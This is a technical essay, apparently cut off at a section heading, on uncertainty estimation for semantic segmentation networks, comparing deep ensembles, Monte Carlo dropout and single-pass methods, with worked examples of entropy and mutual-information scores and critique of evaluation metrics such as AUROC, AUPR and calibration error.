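# Uncertainty estimation for segmentation networks: ensembles, pseudo-ensembles and deterministic methods, and what they cost in speed and accuracy

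## Unknown objects in segmentation and how uncertainty is measured

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. Automated-driving systems use it to identify where the vehicle can go and what is in the way, and medical software uses it to outline structures in scans. Developers choose the list of classes before training, and the network gives every pixel a label from that list, even when the pixel shows an object that belongs to none of the classes. Uncertainty estimation methods also give each pixel a score, which should be higher where the label is likely to be wrong.

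The first fatality from an assisted driving system came in May 2016, after the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, argue that a high uncertainty on those pixels might have let the system avoid the crash. Researchers disagree on whether uncertainty can be estimated both reliably and fast enough for a moving car. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Aware Observer Network for Out-of-Distribution Object Segmentation*, sort the available methods into three families and judge all three too inaccurate or too slow for real-time use. How well that judgment holds depends heavily on what counts as an unknown object and which score measures its detection.

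### From image to class probabilities

A colour image of height H and width W enters the network as an array of H × W × 3 numbers. One run of the image through the network, from input to output, is a forward pass. Most of the work in a forward pass happens in the backbone, the large part of the network that computes features (arrays of numbers that summarise edges, textures and shapes). A smaller part, the head, turns the features into class scores. In the notation of Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, the output is a score $y_{i,s}$ for every pixel $i$ and every class $s$ out of $S$ classes. The softmax function converts the scores at a pixel into probabilities:

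$$p_{i,s} = \frac{\exp(y_{i,s})}{\sum_{c=1}^{S}\exp(y_{i,c})}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

The softmax probabilities of the $S$ known classes sum to one at each pixel, so no probability is left for "none of these". Softmax also discards the absolute size of the scores, because its result depends only on the differences between them. In a network with two classes, scores of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 0.993, and so do scores of −5 and −10, although the second pair might mean that the pixel fits neither class.

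A softmax could in principle respond to an unknown object by assigning equal probability, $1/S$, to each of the $S$ classes. Ordinary training does not teach the network to do this, because the loss depends only on the probability it assigns to the correct label of familiar pixels. Developers can add a "void" class for everything else, and Chan and colleagues include such a classifier among the methods they compare. The network must learn this class from labelled examples, which cannot cover everything that might lie on a road.

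### Unknown unknowns and their stand-in

An unknown unknown is an input of a kind that nobody anticipated and that neither the training data nor the list of classes covers. Nobody can collect a test set of such inputs, because that would require anticipating them. Researchers instead use out-of-distribution (OOD) pixels as a proxy. These are pixels of objects whose class is not among the training classes.

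In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) use three datasets with different kinds of OOD pixels. For CamVid OOD, they pasted an animal from one of 19 species at a random place in each of the 233 test images of CamVid, a small road-scene dataset. BDD Anomaly consists of real photographs. Its makers treated motorcycles and trains as anomalies and removed every image containing them from the training set. StreetHazards comes from a driving simulator and has 250 kinds of anomaly, including dinosaurs and UFOs. A pasted animal has sharp edges and odd lighting that a real deer would lack, so a method may do well on CamVid OOD by detecting these flaws, which would not help it on a real road.

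Authors also differ on what counts as OOD. Besnier and colleagues (2021) apply the term to any region without associated training labels, and include noise and image alterations. Chan and colleagues restrict it to objects of a new kind and exclude domain shift, meaning changes of weather, time of day or place. This restriction is hard to enforce in practice. Several methods they tested did badly on images with unfamiliar road surfaces, and they suspect that those methods react more to the change of scene than to the object in it.

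### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A network's prediction for a pixel can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as sensor noise or a boundary that runs through the middle of a pixel. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more training data can reduce it but does not remove aleatoric uncertainty. In Kendall and Gal's street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty is high along object outlines and on distant objects. Epistemic uncertainty is high on visually difficult pixels, including those of a footpath that the network failed to segment, where aleatoric uncertainty was low.

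Unknown objects cause epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the network's own weights. A single class distribution can express noise in the data but does not capture this uncertainty, according to *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019). Most methods estimate it by considering what other plausible networks would have predicted for the same pixel.

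Kendall and Gal tested the distinction in 2017 with a DenseNet (a convolutional network), using 50 randomly perturbed forward passes per image. When they enlarged the training set from a quarter of CamVid to all of it, the epistemic measure on CamVid test images fell from 1.96 to 1.36 (in thousandths), while the aleatoric measure showed no trend (0.106 and 0.111). When they then gave the fully trained road-scene network images of indoor rooms, the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, to 11.8, and the aleatoric measure more than doubled, to 0.264. Their segmentation results therefore give less support than they suggest to their conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.

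In *VALUES*, a framework for validating uncertainty methods in segmentation, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) object that comparing average scores between datasets does not show how well a score separates individual cases. In their experiments they deliberately introduced both kinds of uncertainty. For street scenes, they trained an HRNet (a segmentation network) on frames from the video game GTA5, randomly swapped some class labels with a probability of one third to create ambiguity, and used real Cityscapes photographs as the unfamiliar data. Epistemic measures detected the unfamiliar data in all their datasets, but on lung scans, where four human raters had drawn differing outlines, they often responded to the raters' disagreement as well. The paper concludes that researchers should not assume these measures separate the two kinds of uncertainty on real data. GTA5 and Cityscapes share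 the same classes, so the street-scene result concerns unfamiliar appearance and provides little direct evidence about unknown objects.

### Four scores for a pixel

Suppose that $M$ members each produce a probability vector $p^{(m)}$ for the same pixel. The members may be separate networks or repeated random passes through one network. Write $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}$ for their average and $H(p) = -\sum_s p_s \log p_s$ for the entropy of a distribution, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Four scores are in common use:

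- Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the top class, $\max_s p_s$. Detectors use one minus this value, so that a higher score means more doubt. It needs only one member.
- Predictive entropy, $H(\bar p)$, is the entropy of the averaged probabilities and measures total uncertainty.
- Expected entropy, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})$, is the average of the members' own entropies. It serves as the aleatoric measure.
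- Mutual information, $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})$, is what remains when one subtracts expected entropy from predictive entropy. It measures how far the members disagree and serves as the epistemic measure.

Subtracting the members' average entropy can distinguish pixels that have the same predictive entropy. In an example with two classes and two members, both members output (0.5, 0.5) at pixel A, while at pixel B one outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). The average is (0.5, 0.5) at both pixels, so the predictive entropy is $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats at both. Each member's entropy is also 0.693 at pixel A, so the mutual information is zero. At pixel B each member's entropy is only $-0.99\log 0.99 - 0.01\log 0.01 = 0.056$, so the mutual information is 0.637.

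| Pixel | Member 1 | Member 2 | 1 − top averaged probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| C | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Pixel A looks like a blurred boundary between two familiar classes. Pixel B shows the desired pattern for an unknown object, where training did not determine the answer and the members predict different classes. Either member alone would have reported 99% confidence at pixel B. Pixel C is a problem if both members confidently agree on a wrong label, because all four scores stay low and averaging more members of the same kind does not help.

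Mutual information cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 0.693 for two members, so pixel B is already close to the maximum. The formula printed in the 2022 text of Chan and colleagues has the wrong sign on its second term, so it adds the expected entropy instead of subtracting it. It would give pixel A a score of 1.386 and pixel B 0.749, wrongly ranking A above B.

Uncertainty measures are not named consistently. Kendall and Gal use the entropy of the averaged prediction and discuss it under epistemic uncertainty, but Kahl and colleagues point out that it also includes aleatoric uncertainty. Besnier and colleagues use the same measure for their ensemble and dropout baselines. A weak result for an ensemble may therefore be due as much to the choice of score as to the ensemble itself.

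### Scores for a detector

The standard accuracy score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU of a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the annotation assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and mIoU is the average over all classes. If a network marks 100 pixels as car, the annotation marks 120, and 80 coincide, the IoU for cars is 80/140, or 0.57. Unknown objects belong to none of these classes, so mIoU does not measure how well a method detects them. Comparisons of uncertainty methods should still include it, because some methods alter the segmentation network and can make its segmentation less accurate.

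A detector flags a pixel as OOD if the pixel's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of unknown pixels that are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of known pixels that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown. Three scores summarize these rates.

- AUROC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing earns 0.5.
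- AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing earns the share of unknown pixels in the data, which may be a fraction of a percent.
- FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels. Lower is better.

A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be close to useless on the road. For example, if an unknown object covers 1,000 pixels of a one-million-pixel image, a threshold that flags 95% of those pixels and 5% of the rest produces 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones. Precision is only 1.9%, although an ROC curve drawn with straight lines through that point has an area of 0.95 under it. If the object covered 100,000 pixels instead, the same two rates would give a precision of 68% and the same ROC curve.

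AUROC and AUPR can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Chan and colleagues applied maximum softmax probability to RoadObstacle21, a set of 327 images of obstacles on roads, using a DeepLabV3+ network trained on Cityscapes. In their 2022 results, it reached an AUROC of 95.5% and an AUPR of 10.0%. A score based on distances between features had a slightly lower AUROC, 95.1%, but nearly twice the AUPR, 19.5%.

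AUPR also depends on which pixels count as positive. For maximum softmax probability on CamVid OOD, with a Bayesian SegNet as the segmentation network, Besnier and colleagues report an AUPR of 94.9 in 2021 and 11.45 in 2022. The 2022 paper states that only OOD pixels are positive. The 2021 paper most likely treated correctly labelled pixels, the great majority, as positive, because an autoencoder baseline with an AUROC of 59.3, not far above guessing, still has an AUPR of 87.1 there. Swapping the positive class would leave AUROC unchanged, but the softmax AUROC also differs, at 83.2 in 2021 and 76.7 in 2022, so the earlier evaluation probably counted ordinary segmentation mistakes together with the animals. AUPR figures from the two papers should therefore not be compared directly.

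Expected calibration error (ECE) measures something else, namely whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. One sorts the $N$ pixels into bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pixels in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of them with the right label and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. If the pixels in a bin have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, that bin contributes a gap of 0.1, weighted by its size. Besnier and colleagues use a variant in 2021, adaptive calibration error, that sizes the bins according to where most predictions fall. Its values are not interchangeable with ECE.

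### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Finding unknown objects, finding the network's own errors, and calibration are separate tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Every unknown object produces an error, because none of the network's labels fits it. But most errors occur on familiar classes, along boundaries and on small or distant objects. *FSNet* (2021) treats detecting errors, or failure detection, as a separate task and measures it both on images like those in the training set and on images from other road datasets. Errors on familiar classes make unknown objects harder to find. Besnier and colleagues observed in 2022 that an image of a crowd of pedestrians, with its many outlines, has a higher anomaly score on average than an image with a single unknown object in the middle of the road.

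Methods rank differently on the two tasks. ConfidNet is an auxiliary network that detects the main network's errors by learning to predict the score of the true class. In 2021 experiments by Besnier and colleagues, its FPR95 on ordinary CamVid images was 52.2%, about the same as the 52.5% for dropout sampling with 50 forward passes. On the images with pasted animals, FPR95 was 60.9% for ConfidNet and 49.3% for dropout sampling. The best uncertainty score also depends on the task. Kahl and colleagues found that predictive entropy did well at detecting failures on familiar data, where errors have either cause, and that epistemic measures were mostly better at recognising unfamiliar images.

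A network can be perfectly calibrated and still give no useful signal for detecting unknown objects. If it is right on 90% of pixels and reports a confidence of 0.9 on every one, its ECE is zero, but its confidence cannot rank any pixel above another. In practice, temperature scaling can improve calibration while barely changing detection. It divides all class scores by one constant, chosen on a validation set, before the softmax. In a 2021 comparison of eleven methods on CamVid OOD, it lowered the adaptive calibration error of the plain softmax from 0.510 to 0.356, the best result, but raised AUROC only from 83.2 to 83.7, which placed it seventh. Softmax confidence also cannot be strictly calibrated on OOD pixels. Every available label is wrong there, so the correct confidence would be zero, but the top softmax probability over $S$ classes cannot fall below $1/S$.

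### The three families and the claim against them

In July 2022, Besnier and colleagues grouped the methods into families in one sentence of their introduction, citing one work for each family.

- Ensembles are several networks trained separately, whose predictions one averages and compares. The citation is to the 2017 paper on deep ensembles by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell.
- Pseudo-ensembles obtain several predictions from one network, or from members that share most of their weights. The citation is to Kendall and Gal, who used dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network, during prediction as well as training.
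- Deterministic methods derive uncertainty from a single, non-random forward pass. The citation is to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who in 2017 proposed maximum softmax probability as a baseline.

The word "pseudo-ensemble" has an older and rather different history. Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, start from a parent model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. A random process draws a disturbance $\xi$, for instance a choice of units to switch off, and the parent under that disturbance is a child model $f_\theta(x;\xi)$. Training minimises the expected loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the individual children over the training pairs of input $x$ and label $y$:

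$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(x;\xi),\,y\bigr)$$

Bachman and colleagues wanted a single model that tolerates disturbance, so they added a penalty on differences between the outputs of the child models and the parent model. They say this penalty minimises diversity among the members. On handwritten digits, training with the penalty gave an error of 1.08%, about the same as standard dropout at 1.05%.

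Training ensemble members to agree can conflict with uncertainty estimation, which uses their disagreement as the signal. The two aims are compatible only if the members learn to agree on familiar inputs but still disagree on unfamiliar ones, and nothing in the training objective guarantees this. Later work on low-cost ensembles raises a milder form of the same concern. *Prune and Tune Ensembles* (2022) and *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) both describe pseudo-ensembles as using less memory than true ensembles but being less diverse, because their members share weights and structure. *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* also discusses "model soups" under the heading of pseudo-ensembles. These average the weights of several fine-tuned networks into one network, which makes a single prediction per image, so there is no disagreement to measure.

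Besnier and colleagues write that all three families are "either inaccurate or slow" and therefore unsuitable for real-time application. They do not define real time, but it commonly means that the latency, the time from receiving a frame to delivering its result, must stay below the interval between frames, about 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. By that definition, the claim depends on the hardware and the size of the segmentation network, and it could stop being true with faster hardware or a smaller network.

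The 2022 paper provides only narrow evidence. It compares the group's own observer network, a second network that predicts the segmentation network's errors, with maximum softmax probability and with dropout at 50 forward passes. Maximum softmax probability, the simplest deterministic method, is the only baseline from that family. The paper tests no ensemble and gives no frame times.

The 2021 paper makes an earlier and broader version of the claim, that current methods are "either accurate or fast but not both", drawing on ten competing methods. Yet its own overview of the field rates some methods as both. It lists prior networks, a deterministic method, as accurate, fast and memory-efficient, and objects only that they need an additional set of OOD data for training. It rates a reconstruction method based on a generative network just as highly but criticises its unstable training. Both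 objections concern training and not the time needed to process a camera frame.

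## Deep ensembles: several networks trained separately

Deep ensembles require the most computation of the three families, and researchers usually judge lighter methods against them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls them the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty. Engineers had long averaged the predictions of several networks to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell used the same technique to estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). This is the preprint of the 2017 paper that Besnier and colleagues cite.

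### The method step by step

1. Choose a network and a training loss. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in segmentation, is one, so the network needs no modification.
2. Give M copies of the network different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order.
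4. At prediction, run the image through all M networks, which takes M forward passes.
5. At each pixel, average the M probability vectors to get $\bar p$, and take its top class as the label.
6. Compute an uncertainty score, either the entropy of $\bar p$ or a measure of how far the members disagree.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default. They measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p_s\log(p_s/q_s)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Averaged over the members, the divergence from $\bar p$ is the mutual information of the previous section:

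$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(m)}\,\|\,\bar p\bigr)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_s p^{(m)}_s\log p^{(m)}_s-\sum_s \bar p_s\log\bar p_s=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)$$

Their own formula sums over the members without dividing by M, so its values are M times larger.

Older ensembles often trained each member on a different random sample of the data (bagging). A sample of N images drawn with replacement from a set of N contains on average only $1-(1-1/N)^N$ of the distinct images, or about 63%. In the 2016 experiments, bagging made the results worse, and random starts with random data orders were enough. Medical segmentation offers a related shortcut, because cross-validation already produces several networks trained on different parts of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) warns against treating these as a deep ensemble for uncertainty estimation. One difficulty is that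 the training sets overlap, so no scan is new to every member. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, points this out and instead trains three networks on one fixed split with different random seeds.

### Why separate starts give different functions

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss on the training images. Very many weight settings achieve a similarly low loss, but they can give different predictions on other images. The loss is like the height of a landscape over all possible weight settings, with basins where the loss is low. Training moves downhill from the starting point, so different starting points can lead to different basins.

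In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether networks in different basins also make different predictions. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted the test images on which two networks chose different labels. Snapshots from late in a single training run mostly agreed with each other. Networks from different starts disagreed far more, although their accuracy was similar. Fort et al. also generated variants of one trained network by dropout and by three other kinds of random change to its weights. Some variants lay far from the original in weight space but still made similar predictions. These results are the main theoretical argument for training networks separately despite the extra computation.

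The difference persisted on unfamiliar images. When the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown photographs of house numbers, the summed divergence was 0.384 among five independent networks, 0.153 among snapshots of one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 among the random variants for which Fort and colleagues give a figure. They also separated the two sources of randomness and found that starting weights contributed more diversity than data order, though data order mattered more at higher learning rates.

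### When all members start from one pretrained backbone

Developers of segmentation networks usually start with a backbone already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled images, and continue training on street scenes. Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, found that networks trained on Cityscapes or on the GTA video-game images without this first step performed rather poorly. But if all members of an ensemble start with the same backbone, only the head starts at random, which largely removes the random start that matters most in the experiments of Fort and colleagues.

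*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) measured the loss of image classifiers along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks, $\Theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\Theta+\lambda\tilde\Theta$, with $\lambda$ running from 0 to 1. If the loss rises sharply along this line, the two networks lie in different basins. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights generally showed no such rise. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reviews work showing that, after some point early in training, runs that continue with different data orders stay in connected regions of low loss. This plausibly explains the result, because a pretrained backbone has probably passed such a point long before fine-tuning begins.

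Starting all members from the same pretrained checkpoint lowers an ensemble's accuracy moderately. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev et al., 2023) compared ensembles of five ResNet-50 classifiers that shared one checkpoint with ensembles whose members each had their own. With ordinary supervised pretraining, separate checkpoints raised accuracy from 97.52% to 97.69% on CIFAR-10, from 85.65% to 86.82% on CIFAR-100 and from 62.23% to 64.65% on SUN-397, a set of scene photographs that was the hardest of the three tasks. Training that pushed members out of their shared basin, the low-loss region around the checkpoint, did not close the gap, because the individual networks lost the benefit of pretraining and became worse.

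These accuracy figures are for whole-image classification and do not measure how much a shared backbone weakens the detection of unknown objects. A segmentation head is also larger than the single layer replaced in a classifier, so it may add more diversity. In language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that one pretrained model can lead to a small set of basins rather than just one. But *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes deep ensembles as often impractical with large pretrained networks, because they require too much computation and because fine-tuned members tend to settle in the same basin.

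Developers can restore some diversity by choosing different pretrained models, as *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) proposes, although *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) notes that suppliers of large models usually release only one copy. Cygert and colleagues similarly mixed backbones, combining five DeepLabV3+ segmentation networks with three kinds of ImageNet-pretrained backbone and two kinds of image alteration during training. When they trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD, a more varied set of American road scenes, the ensemble reached an mIoU of 56.2%, against 52.6% for the best single network. When they trained on GTA and tested on Cityscapes, the ensemble had an ECE of 1.1%, against 4.05% for the best-calibrated single network. The study gives no matching result for five networks with identical backbones, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the mixture and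 how much from averaging.

### From synthetic streets to real ones

The 2020 version of *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, by Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, is the most careful early comparison of ensembles with dropout sampling in street scenes. They trained DeepLabv3 networks with a ResNet101 backbone on 2,975 computer-generated street images from the Synscapes dataset and tested them on the 500 real photographs of the Cityscapes validation set. The test images therefore had unfamiliar light, textures and streets, but both datasets use the same 19 classes, and the test did not score the networks on objects outside those classes.

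For the ensembles, the researchers trained 26 networks for 40,000 steps each on two NVIDIA TITAN Xp graphics cards. To see how much the results varied, they drew eight random sets of each size, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 members. Any two sets of 16 share at least six networks, so the results at that size vary less than they would among separately trained ensembles. The dropout networks trained for 60,000 steps and used dropout with a probability of 0.5 after the last four blocks of the backbone. They also made 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 predictions per image.

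Besides mIoU and ECE, the study used the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). This is the area between two curves, each showing the error among the remaining pixels as pixels are removed. For one curve, the most uncertain pixels are removed first, and for the other, those with the largest true error. A score of zero means the uncertainty ranks the pixels perfectly by error.

All three measures improved with more predictions for both methods, and generally faster for ensembles. The ensembles' ECE fell steeply at first and then levelled off, as their predictions went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Dropout sampling stopped improving while still somewhat overconfident. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the differences are hard to state exactly. The change from synthetic to real images was hard for the network, whose mIoU stayed in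 the low forties throughout, compared with 76.04% when it was trained on Cityscapes itself.

Gustafsson and colleagues recommend ensembles as the new default and attribute their success to random starting weights, which let the members find different solutions. Their own set-up only partly fits this explanation because, according to the study's supplement, the ResNet101 backbone started from ImageNet weights and only the rest of the network started at random. Either the random head, the data order and the random image crops produced enough diversity, or ensembles need less of it than the researchers' explanation requires. The researchers concede that careful tuning of dropout might close the gap with ensembles on individual tasks.

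### How quickly the gain levels off

Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. Simple statistics predict this. If M estimates each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

The part that averaging can remove shrinks as 1/M, while the part the members share, $\rho\sigma^2$, stays the same however many are added. By this rule, two members should give 56% of the improvement from ten, and four should give 83%.

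Two sets of published figures come fairly close. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured classification error on ImageNet with up to ten Inception networks. Bhandary, Hochgeschwender and colleagues trained up to 20 copies of DarkNet21Seg, which labels points in laser (LiDAR) scans, and tested them on 4,071 scans from the SemanticKITTI driving dataset (*Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds*, 2020). The percentages in brackets are the share of the ten-member improvement already reached.

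| Members | ImageNet error, % (2016) | LiDAR mIoU (2020) | Share expected from the 1/M rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17 | 0.449 | 0% |
| 2 | 20.46 (49%) | 0.469 (56%) | 56% |
| 4 | 19.33 (81%) | 0.473 (67%) | 83% |
| 8 | 18.77 (97%) | 0.484 (97%) | 97% |
| 10 | 18.68 (100%) | 0.485 (100%) | 100% |

The LiDAR ensemble's average IoU was still 0.484 with 20 members. The average also hides losses in some classes. From one network to 20, IoU fell from 0.170 to 0.128 for trucks and from 0.275 to 0.186 for other vehicles, while it rose for bicycles, motorcycles and persons.

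### When the members agree on a wrong answer

The main weakness of an ensemble is that its members can make the same mistake. At pixel C in the previous section, both members output (0.99, 0.01). If that pixel shows an unknown object, its scores are the same as those of an ordinary road pixel on which both members are rightly confident, so no threshold can separate the two.

A simple calculation shows why adding more members may not help. Suppose 10% of unknown objects look so much like a known class that every network confidently accepts them, and each network independently has a 20% chance of making the same mistake on each of the others. A single network then misses 28% of the unknown objects. Two networks both miss 13.6%, and five all miss 10.03%. Further members would catch almost no additional objects, because nearly all the remaining misses are common to every network.

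The 2016 paper contains an early example of such resemblance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and gave it images of letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. This kind of error comes from the image and the list of classes rather than from an odd choice of starting weights, so every network that learned the digits is likely to make it.

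Members can also fail on the same inputs because they have the same architecture and learned from the same images. For example, if a grey texture low in the image is enough to recognise road throughout the training set, all members can come to rely on it. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) compared the image regions that drive different members' predictions and found them more alike in a plain deep ensemble than in ensembles whose training explicitly rewarded differences. A common pretrained backbone is another source of shared errors. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) reports that networks from the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes.

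Networks trained from separate starts are still not fully independent. By the formula of Fort and colleagues, two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images if their errors were unrelated. The separately trained networks in their 2019 tests disagreed less than the formula gives for unrelated errors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a severe case, which it calls epistemic collapse, in networks that process graphs such as road-sensor layouts. Independently started members converged to nearly the same predictions and kept agreeing on shifted data, where their errors grew. Image networks have generally shown more diversity, but the result means that separate training does not guarantee disagreement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering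 simulations, also says that users must check for disagreement by experiment.

Disagreement can also be a poor signal when every member is unsure, because their predictions then have little room to differ. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. Averaged over these sets, the FPR95 was 62.1% using the entropy of a single network, 58.0% using the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, and 78.8% using mutual information, which was worse than one network alone. On most unfamiliar images each member was unsure, like both members at pixel A in the previous section. Mutual information did best only on images that other researchers had selected because a ResNet confidently misclassified them.

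Xia and Bouganis therefore explain the success of ensembles differently. Each member, with a threshold on its uncertainty, is a detector of unfamiliar images. The detectors make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. The paper's results are also a reason to try better scores before adding networks. The energy score, which keeps the absolute size of the class scores that softmax discards, reached an FPR95 of 47.7% with one network, which was better than the entropy of five networks and took a fifth of the computation. Averaging the energy over all five lowered the FPR95 to 43.4%.

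Defenders of ensembles can reply that shared blind spots affect every method that learns from the same data, and that ensembles are still worth having because they make ordinary predictions more accurate and better calibrated. The ImageNet, LiDAR and street-scene results all support this. The calibration argument is the weaker one, since the 2026 survey notes that the advantage of ensembles narrows once single networks are properly calibrated, and temperature scaling requires almost no extra computation. The gain in accuracy is harder to achieve with such a simple correction, but it concerns known classes such as cars and pavements, and does not help reveal a mattress that all members label as road.

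### What an ensemble costs in principle

An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, weight storage and computation per image of a single network. Training happens once, and the members can train at the same time on different machines, but the total can still limit what researchers do. The brain-tumour study used only three members because each training run took about 29 hours, or 87 hours in all. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) reports that, for a network that estimates the distance of every pixel, one dropout model took up 56 MB and 18 ensemble members took up about 1 GB.

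Of an ensemble's demands, computation per image matters most for a moving car, because it recurs with every frame. If five members run one after another on a single processor at 30 frames a second, each has at most 6.6 of the 33 milliseconds available per frame, and averaging and scoring reduce that further. Running them side by side on five processors could bring the delay close to that of one network, but the vehicle must then carry and power all five. Gustafsson and colleagues identify the main drawback of both ensembles and dropout sampling for real-time use as computation that grows linearly with the number of members or samples. They suggest letting the members share the early stages of the network, which would save computation but also make the members more alike.

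## Repeated sampling from one network

Repeated sampling uses one network, which avoids the extra training and storage of a deep ensemble. Developers run the network several times on the same scene, vary the active units, the weights, the image or the video frame between runs, and treat the runs as members of an ensemble. Computation per image still grows with the number of runs, except where the runs can share work. The method helps to find unknown objects only if the variation changes the predictions more on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones.

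### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, a random mask sets the outputs of some units to zero, so the network cannot rely on any single unit. Engineers normally switch dropout off for prediction and rescale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
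2. For a new image, draw a random mask that keeps each unit with probability $p$ and sets it to zero otherwise.
3. Run the image through the masked network and store the class probabilities of every pixel.
4. Repeat with a fresh mask until there are $T$ passes.
5. Average the $T$ probability vectors at each pixel, take the top class as the label, and compute predictive entropy or mutual information.

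Most later papers quote the dropout rate, $1-p$, instead of $p$.

The average is noisy when $T$ is small. If the probability of "road" at a pixel varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is $0.2/\sqrt{10}=0.063$ for 10 passes and 0.028 for 50. Besnier and colleagues used 50 passes in their baselines, while *U-CE* (Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues, 2023) attributes a recommendation of ten to Gal and Ghahramani. Like the members of an ensemble, the passes can run in parallel if the hardware has spare capacity.

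In an early demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani trained small networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them predict a value far beyond the period of the data. With dropout switched off, the network gave an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. The prediction was still implausible with dropout on, but it varied widely between passes. This variation also depended on the design of the network. For a network with the tanh activation function, they drew the uncertainty band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it easier to see.

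Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla brought the method to segmentation in *Bayesian SegNet* (2015). They observed higher uncertainty at object boundaries and on visually difficult objects.

### The variational argument

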